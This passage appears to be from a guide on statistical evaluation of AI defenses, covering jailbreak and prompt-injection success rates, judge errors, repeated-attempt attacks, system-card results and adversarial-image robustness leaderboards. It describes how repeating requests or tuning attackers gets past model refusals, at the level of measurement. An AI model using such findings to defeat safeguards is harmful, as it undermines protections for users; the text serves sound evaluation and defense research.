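The drop on Llama-3.1-8B is statistically significant. Both runs used the same 20 prompts, so a paired test is possible. Given the totals, either the defense stopped eight attacks and let no new ones through, which gives an exact p-value of 0.8%, or it stopped nine and let one new attack through, which gives 2.1%.

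The rise on Mistral-7B is not statistically significant. Even the most favorable arrangement of the 20 prompts gives a p-value of 50%, and the interval includes a drop of 19 points. Niloy and Rahaman call the difference too small to support a strong claim.

They also conclude that the defense's effect depends on the model, and the data give this some support. The changes on the two models differ by 50 points, with an approximate interval of 10 to 84 points, so the defense probably helps Llama-3.1-8B more, whether or not it harms Mistral-7B.

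However, the paper makes eight such comparisons, with four defenses on two models. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.6%, and the drop on Llama-3.1-8B then falls just short of significance in either case. A repeat with all 250 prompts would probably show whether the drop is real, if the judge were reliable.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge in the defense tests was a simple program that counted a response as a successful attack if it had at least 50 characters and contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The list used straight apostrophes, so the program missed refusals written with curly ones. Across the seven models, at least 80 of the 472 responses it counted as successes were refusals, including 49 of the 102 for Llama-3.1-8B.

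This error made two models look very different. Llama-3-8B had a success rate of 16.8% and Llama-3.1-8B had one of 40.8%, each on 250 prompts. The unpaired z is 6.1, so sampling error can't explain the gap. But when Niloy and Rahaman had another language model judge the content of the responses, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

The drop from 45% to 5% under the paraphrase defense also relies on the faulty program's scoring. Some of the nine original successes may have been refusals, and the defense may have changed only their wording. The drop is statistically significant, but nobody yet knows whether it would hold with a better judge.

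Nobody has validated the second judge against human labels. It rated 29.1% of all responses harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% harmful. After seeing the judge's results, the researchers decided to count both categories, so their main success rates are about 11 times as high as they would be if only harmful responses counted.

If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can calculate the effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The expected measured rate is

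measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the true success rate α is 5%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate is then 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.25%, which is nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the reported successes are false. False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are for any good defense.

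Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates are estimated. If the judge flagged 10 of 200 attacks that people confirmed had failed, the Wilson interval for FPR is 2.7% to 9.0%. A measured rate of 9.25% then corresponds to a true rate between under 0.5% and about 7.5%, and sampling error in the attack results and in TPR would widen that range. Checking more responses by hand may therefore improve the estimate more than running more attacks.

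A judge's errors can also bias comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. For one model, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this bias, so they recommend reporting its error rates separately for each model and attack method.

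The prompts can also be invalid. In a widely cited study of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, undefended models complied with 31% to 52% of the "harmful" requests on the first try, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the study's ten requests about political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate the developer's policy in only one case. A high success rate on requests like the other nine is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

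### Several responses to the same prompt

Because responses vary, evaluators often sample several for each prompt. Suppose they sample 10 responses to each of 100 prompts, and half of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The ordinary formula with n = 1,000 gives a half-width of 3.1 points. But later responses to the same prompt add less information than the first, as with repeated attack runs on one image.

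Let m be the number of responses per prompt and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt. Then N responses in total carry as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, this is 1,000/5.5, or about 182 trials, and the half-width is 7.3 points.

| Test, with ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent trials | Half-width at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 100 | 9.8 points |
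| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 182 | 7.3 points |
| 100 prompts, unlimited responses | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Using a different prompt for each of the 1,000 responses cuts the confidence interval's half-width by more than half. The correlation between responses to the same prompt varies from test to test. If the prompts' success probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correlation would be 1/3, and the half-width for 10 responses to each of 100 prompts would be 6.2 percentage points.

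Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the responses to each prompt and computing the standard error from the 100 averages, as for a randomized image defense. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this and warns against treating all the answers as independent.

Different prompts can be related too, for example if a test set contains the same harmful request in five wordings or ten languages. Miller treats each such group as a cluster and adds a term for the correlation within it:

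clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − M)(sⱼ − M)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same cluster, M is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each asked in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

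A model's temperature controls how random its word choices are. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn moderate success probabilities into all-or-nothing results, which vary more from prompt to prompt. In a safety test, the evaluator could also miss a prompt that succeeds one time in 20.

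### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. A defense with a reported attack success rate of 1% after one try is therefore not necessarily better than one with a rate of 63% after 100 tries.

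Chouldechova and colleagues identified an unequal comparison in a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an earlier one. The new method was allowed 392 responses per request, while the earlier one was allowed only one. With a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

They also tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat the requests from the study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one try succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, though under a somewhat different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

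The formula for k tries can't convert one published rate into another, because success probabilities differ between prompts. Suppose the average one-try success rate is 1%. If every prompt has a 1% chance, 63% of them will succeed within 100 tries. If one prompt in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. The prompt-injection results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lie between these extremes.

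| Model | One try | More tries | Prediction if every try had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Evaluators therefore have to measure the rate for each number of tries that matters. If they sample m responses to a prompt and c succeed, the chance that k of those responses, chosen at random, include a success is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 10 responses, the estimate for five tries is 50%. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives the overall rate, and the sample size for the confidence interval is still the number of prompts.

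Repetition also makes it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, a prompt that never works will appear to succeed at least once in 10 tries about 40% of the time, and in 100 tries about 99% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a 100% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. The study leaves open how many of the extra successes from repetition are real and how many are incoherent answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

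### The debate over error bars

Miller argues that researchers should treat a language-model test as an experiment on a sample of questions. He recommends the normal approximation for confidence intervals, clustered standard errors for related questions, and paired differences for comparing models. He considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. He calculates that under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions, even in a paired test with no randomness in the answers.

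Bowyer and colleagues accept these methods for tests with thousands of questions but object to them for small ones. Many newer tests have only tens or hundreds of questions, because good questions are expensive to write, and researchers often divide even large tests into small categories. The paraphrase test's single success in 20 illustrates the problem. Niloy and Rahaman use Student's t distribution for their intervals on 250 prompts, and the table includes the interval that method would give for the paraphrase result.

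| Method | 95% interval for 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Student's t | −5.5% to 15.5% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The upper end of the interval is about eight or nine points lower with the first two methods than with the other two. Someone deciding whether to deploy the defense would care most about the upper end.

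Accurate confidence intervals are harder to compute when test questions are clustered. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely when the test was small. The Wilson interval also failed, because it is valid only for independent questions. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success probability had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

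Bayesian intervals depend on a prior, an assumption about which rates are likely before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior. When they simulated models that were much better or worse than this prior assumes, the intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's. They add that the extra computation is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the test.

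The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller also assumes a large number of questions. His methods are fine when a test has many hundreds of independent prompts or clusters and the success rate is well away from 0% and 100%. Tests of good defenses often meet neither condition. For a few dozen unrelated prompts with one response each, the Wilson interval works well. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses it because several of its rates are close to 0% or 100%. For a small test with repeated responses or related prompts, the clustered Bayesian model is safer. For larger tests, *evalci* (2026) provides free software that computes clustered and paired intervals from per-question results.

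Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with validity than with sampling error. A confidence interval can be correct even when the comparison is invalid, as when a success rate after 392 tries is compared with a rate after one. The gap between the two Llama models supports their view, because it was false despite a z of 6.1. Evaluators should therefore check that the prompts, number of tries and judge match before choosing an interval formula.

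### Developers' system cards in 2026

Developers publish many of these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In its coding test, an automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table shows results for models using extended thinking, with and without probes. Probes are an added safeguard that checks for injected instructions.

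| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Reporting the success rate both per attempt and per scenario is good practice, because 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios give very different impressions of the same test. If every attempt against Opus 5 had the same 0.56% chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had a success instead of 13, so the successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. With probes, fewer attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, but the successes were spread over more scenarios.

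The 8,000 attempts per model make the test look more precise than it is. The 95% Wilson interval for 13 of 40 scenarios is 20% to 48%. The card describes Opus 5 as somewhat less robust than Sonnet 5, but whether the difference between 13 broken scenarios for Opus 5 and 7 for Sonnet 5 is significant depends on how many scenarios broke both models. If all seven that broke Sonnet 5 also broke Opus 5, the exact paired p-value is 3%. If only six did, it is 7%.

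The developers had also optimized this attacker against earlier models before using it on the new ones. An attacker tuned on Opus 5 might do better, so the measured attack success rates are only lower bounds. If the earlier models included Opus 4.8, part of the apparent improvement since Opus 4.8 may be due to the attacker having been tuned on that model.

The card's tables show the best scores in bold, with a note that the bolding ignores the margin of error. In one place, the text does account for that margin and describes a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts as noise. Those attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and all 11 or 12 successes in each run came from a single scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, likewise describes a small drop in election-integrity scores as within the margin of error.

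In a browser test with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, no attack got past Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would put the upper end of the Wilson interval for the attack success rate at 0.3%. If we count scenarios instead, the upper end is 2.9%, meaning that up to 2.9% of similar scenarios could have at least one success in 10 attempts. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the same test, which is too small a difference to separate the two models.

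Other developers report different quantities. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 32.5-point gap would be statistically significant with only a few dozen requests per model, so Astra is very likely better on those tests. But the 8.5% of requests that Astra does not refuse is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 prompt-injection attempts, because the attacks, the goals and the definition of success all differ.

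## Writing and checking the results table

Many readers look only at the results table, so it must include enough information for them to judge a defense without reading the code. The next table shows the minimum to report for one defense, using invented numbers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% |
| Bundled error | 46.0% (95% Wilson interval 42.9% to 49.1%) |
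| Inputs | 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, chosen before any attack, with a published list |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus an adaptive PGD with 1,000 steps of 1/255 and 10 random starts |
| Runs | One trained model, one run of the panel |
| Comparison | McNemar's test against the best earlier defense on the same images |

Clean accuracy belongs next to the robust result because a defense can lower it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If a defense can reject inputs, they ask for a curve that shows how clean accuracy falls as the defense rejects more.

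They also ask for every attack setting and an explanation of how the evaluator chose it, so readers can see how far the evaluator adapted the attack to the defense. No table can hold every detail, so they recommend releasing the code and the exact model tested. They note that the researchers who re-evaluated a group of 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

### A separate table for the individual attacks

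Error rates for the individual attacks go in a second, diagnostic table, where readers can check for gradient masking and see whether the adaptive attack broke any inputs that the standard ones missed. Useful columns are each attack's error rate over all inputs, its computing budget, and the number of inputs that it alone broke. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one full of near-duplicates.

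Software logs are a poor source for this table. The documentation for RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, includes a sample run on 50 images, 46 of which the model classifies correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of the 46. The second is run only on the remaining 27 and breaks 1 of them. This 4% rate makes the second attack look almost useless, but it doesn't measure how many of the 46 images that attack would break on its own.

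### Denominators

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and attacks break 360 of those 900. A paper could report this result in at least three ways.

| Reported figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | (100 + 360) / 1,000 | 46% |
| Attack success rate on images the model first got right | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| Successful attacks as a share of all images | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

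Robust accuracy is 54%. A reader who subtracts the 40% from 100% gets 60%, which is six points too high. The conversion is

attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

so a table that gives clean accuracy lets readers recover either figure. Some papers use yet another definition. Carlini and colleagues note that they count any change in the model's answer as a success, even if the original answer was wrong.

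The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate can change a ranking, because a model with low clean accuracy has fewer correct predictions for an attack to change. RobustBench lists a model trained for provable robustness with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy, which ranked 92nd among the CIFAR-10 defenses in April 2026. Its attack success rate is 27.0%. A model by Carmon and colleagues has a higher robust accuracy, 59.53%, but also a higher attack success rate, 33.6%, because its clean accuracy is 89.69%. The first model would rise to about 11th place if the defenses were ranked by attack success rate.

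### Rows that are not comparable

Rows are comparable only if the evaluator used the same attacks, inputs and ε for all of them. Even a small difference in these settings matters when the rows have similar accuracies. On RobustBench, seven CIFAR-10 entries are marked as using ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). One is TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, with 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. If its accuracy falls linearly as ε grows, using the full 8/255 would lower its robust accuracy by about 0.4 points, which is more than its 0.24-point lead over the next model tested at 8/255.

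Two versions of the same attack can give different robust errors for the same model. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured 42.3% robust error for one model with the PGD settings from the TRADES paper and 43.2% with their own implementation.

Authors also copy figures for earlier defenses from the original papers, even after later attacks have disproved them. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, new papers should report 80%. For example, RobustBench lists the published robust accuracy of the best model by Rice and colleagues as 58%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%. Compared with the old figure, a new defense that really reached 55% would look three points worse than this model, although it would be 1.6 points better. Copying old figures therefore puts carefully tested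 defenses at a disadvantage, and it may tempt authors to test their own defenses with weak attacks.

A new defense usually gets more tuning than the baselines, because its designers try many settings for it but run the baselines with the defaults. The fair remedy is to give every method the same number of tuning trials and report that number.

### Choosing the checkpoint

For ordinary image classifiers, the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is usually about as good as any, but Rice and colleagues found that this is not true of adversarial training. Robust error on the test set drops sharply when training first switches to smaller steps, then climbs again while robust loss on the training set keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives robust error under PGD, and SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

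| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These gaps are as large as the improvements that papers on new training methods report. TRADES had seemed to be a substantial advance over ordinary adversarial training, but its headline figure came from an early checkpoint chosen on the test set. When Rice and colleagues chose checkpoints in this way for both methods, TRADES had 44.1% robust error and ordinary adversarial training had 42.3%. At the end of training the figures were 50.6% and 51.4%. Only a comparison of the best TRADES checkpoint with the last ordinary one gives TRADES a large lead, of about seven points. (The attack settings were not identical throughout, but that should matter by only about a point.)

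Choosing a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set also makes that accuracy slightly too high, because the checkpoint did best partly by luck. The effect was small in the one case that Rice and colleagues measured. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked those during training, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. So giving only one method early stopping is the larger danger. Still, a separate validation set is easy to set aside and removes the doubt, and it matters more for methods whose results vary a lot between epochs (passes through the training data). With 500,000 extra images labeled by another classifier, robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a spread of 4.3 points, while the best epoch reached 40.2%.

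Later work tries to prevent the overfitting instead of stopping before it. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* replaces the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one. In its CIFAR-10 example, robust test loss stays low to the end of training and ends below that of the ordinary network's best early checkpoint. Other researchers average the model's weights over many training steps. RobustBench lists one design with and without this averaging, at 62.54% and 61.56%, a gap too small to distinguish from sampling error with an unpaired test. Whatever the method, the paper should state which checkpoint it used and which images the choice was based on.

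### Accuracy at more than one ε

Results at a single ε can hide that one defense is better against small changes and another against large ones. Here are robust accuracies for two hypothetical defenses.

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 94% | 84% | 70% | 44% | 22% | 8% |
| Defense B | 84% | 77% | 69% | 52% | 36% | 22% |

Testing only at 8/255 would show B ahead by eight points, while testing only at 2/255 would show A ahead by seven. The curves cross at about 4.4/255. Neither defense is more robust at every ε, so which one to deploy depends on how large a change the attacker can make. An evaluator who wants a single headline figure should choose its ε before seeing the curves.

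Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which also exposes broken attacks. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change give the whole curve from one run. PGD needs a fixed limit, so the evaluator has to search for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) used binary search, which tries a middle value and then continues in the upper or lower half. With 64 possible limits, this takes six attacks per image instead of 64. Dong ran white-box attacks for 20 iterations at each limit, which is few by the standards described earlier, so curves made this way may somewhat overstate robustness.

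If an evaluator counts each successful attack as a success at every larger perturbation limit, the robust accuracy curve never rises. This can hide a weak attack, so it helps to look at the raw results first.

### RobustBench as a shared results table

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by having one team run the same attacks on everyone's models. Croce and colleagues admit only defenses that AutoAttack can test reliably:

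- The gradient of the model's output with respect to the image must not be zero in general.
- The model must give the same answer every time it sees the same image.
- The model must not run an optimization of its own while classifying, for example to search for a clean version of the image.

New entries also need a public paper, and their designers have to share the trained model. Croce and colleagues temporarily accept entries without a shared model and mark them as unverified. The restrictions exclude most of the diffusion purifiers discussed earlier, so the top entry is not necessarily the most robust defense known. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defense.

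One column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and a second gives the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found. The second column determines the ranking. A third column flags results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

All ImageNet entries use the same random subset of 5,000 images and the same ε. But models may resize the images differently, so the attacker can change more pixels for some models than for others.

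The next table shows the top two entries on three of the leaderboards in spring 2026, with z from the unpaired test.

| Leaderboard | First | Second | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, April 2026 | 73.71% | 73.10% | 0.61 points | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, May 2026 | 42.66% | 42.25% | 0.41 points | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, May 2026 | 59.68% | 59.56% | 0.12 points | 0.1 |

None of these gaps exceeds sampling error by this test. A paired test might find a significant difference between the top two models on CIFAR-10, but only if their results differ on fewer than about 970 of the 10,000 images. That is possible because the second model is the first with one component added. The ImageNet gap of six images would be significant only if the two models' results differed on no other images, which is very unlikely for models from different papers.

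The first CIFAR-10 model leads the third, at 71.59%, by more than sampling error (z = 3.4). Among the top ten, only the gap between second and third place is significant in an unpaired test of neighboring entries. On ImageNet, the first six entries are statistically tied with the leader. The CIFAR-10 top ten all date from 2023 or 2024, which may reflect slower updates to the leaderboard as much as slower progress.

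### Defenses fitted to the standard attacks

When designers know which attacks decide the ranking, they can end up with defenses that resist those attacks and few others. This can happen unintentionally if they keep whatever raises the AutoAttack score. RobustBench has some direct evidence of this from models built by adding a component to an existing robust model. MeanSparse, for example, is applied after training and suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The last row is a model by Kang and colleagues with a block that solves a differential equation. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate page for that dataset.

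| Component and dataset | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the fourth CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, and AutoAttack alone would have ranked MeanSparse first on both datasets. But all four modified models were less accurate than their originals under a better attack. For MeanSparse, that attack was APGD with BPDA, the substitute-gradient technique. For the last model, it included adversarial images transferred from the original. Two of the drops in accuracy are small enough to be sampling error, so the safest conclusion is that the additions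 did not help.

The objection is much weaker for plain adversarial training. Of the 98 defenses on the CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy. The difference is at most 0.13 points for the eleven that are adversarially trained networks without extra components, and 0.37 to 11.1 points for the other five. For the remaining 82 defenses, the two accuracies are identical, which could mean stronger attacks failed or nobody tried any. Talluri cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses, so some of those 82 figures are probably a little too high.

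Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations, and the RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. A paper that cites a RobustBench figure should therefore give the best known accuracy and the date. If the defense adds a component to an existing model, the paper should also include an attack aimed at that component.

### Auditing a results table

A hypothetical paper reports these results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and concludes that its new defense beats the best earlier one by 4 points and ordinary adversarial training by 23.

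| Defense | Images | Attack | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defense | 1,000 | PGD, 20 steps | Best on these images | 90.0% | 70.0% ± 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | Same 1,000 | AutoAttack | Last | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| Earlier defense | 10,000 | As published | Not stated | 89.0% | 66.0% |

A note under the table defines 70.0% as the share of images classified correctly before the attack that were still classified correctly after it, and ± 0.2 as the standard deviation over five runs of the attack.

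The denominator in the new defense's row is the easiest fault to correct. It should be all 1,000 images, as in the other rows. The defense classified 900 images correctly without an attack and 630 of those correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy is 630/1,000, or 63.0%.

The new defense was also tested against a weaker attack than adversarial training was, so the auditor runs AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on both models. The new defense now classifies 560 images (56.0%) correctly under attack, and adversarial training stays at 47.0%.

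The 66.0% figure for the earlier defense is out of date because a later paper reduced it to about 41%. Under the auditor's panel, the earlier defense classifies 405 of the same 1,000 images correctly, or 40.5%. With this correction, the new defense's lead grows from 4 points to 15.5.

The authors used the test images to pick the best checkpoint for their own defense, but they used the last checkpoint for adversarial training. The auditor then retrains both models and chooses each checkpoint on 1,000 images held out from the training set. The new defense falls to 55.4% and adversarial training rises to 54.0%, so most of the remaining lead came from robust overfitting in the baseline.

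The ± 0.2 measures only how much the result varies with the attack's random choices. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the new defense is about three points either way. To compare the two models, the auditor counts the images that only one of them classified correctly under attack. The new defense has 62 and adversarial training has 48, so McNemar's statistic is 14²/110, or 1.8, well below the 3.84 needed for significance.

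| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defense | 89.6% | 55.4% | 52.3% to 58.5% |
| Adversarial training | 83.9% | 54.0% | 50.9% to 57.1% |
| Earlier defense | 88.7% | 40.5% | 37.5% to 43.6% |

All three rows now use the same 1,000 images, panel and ε. The new model's lead over adversarial training in robust accuracy has shrunk from 23 points to 1.4, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.5. Its clean accuracy is 5.7 points higher than the adversarially trained model's, with an interval from 2.7 to 8.7, a result the earlier table obscured. Under this panel, its robust accuracy is probably less than a point lower, if it is lower at all.
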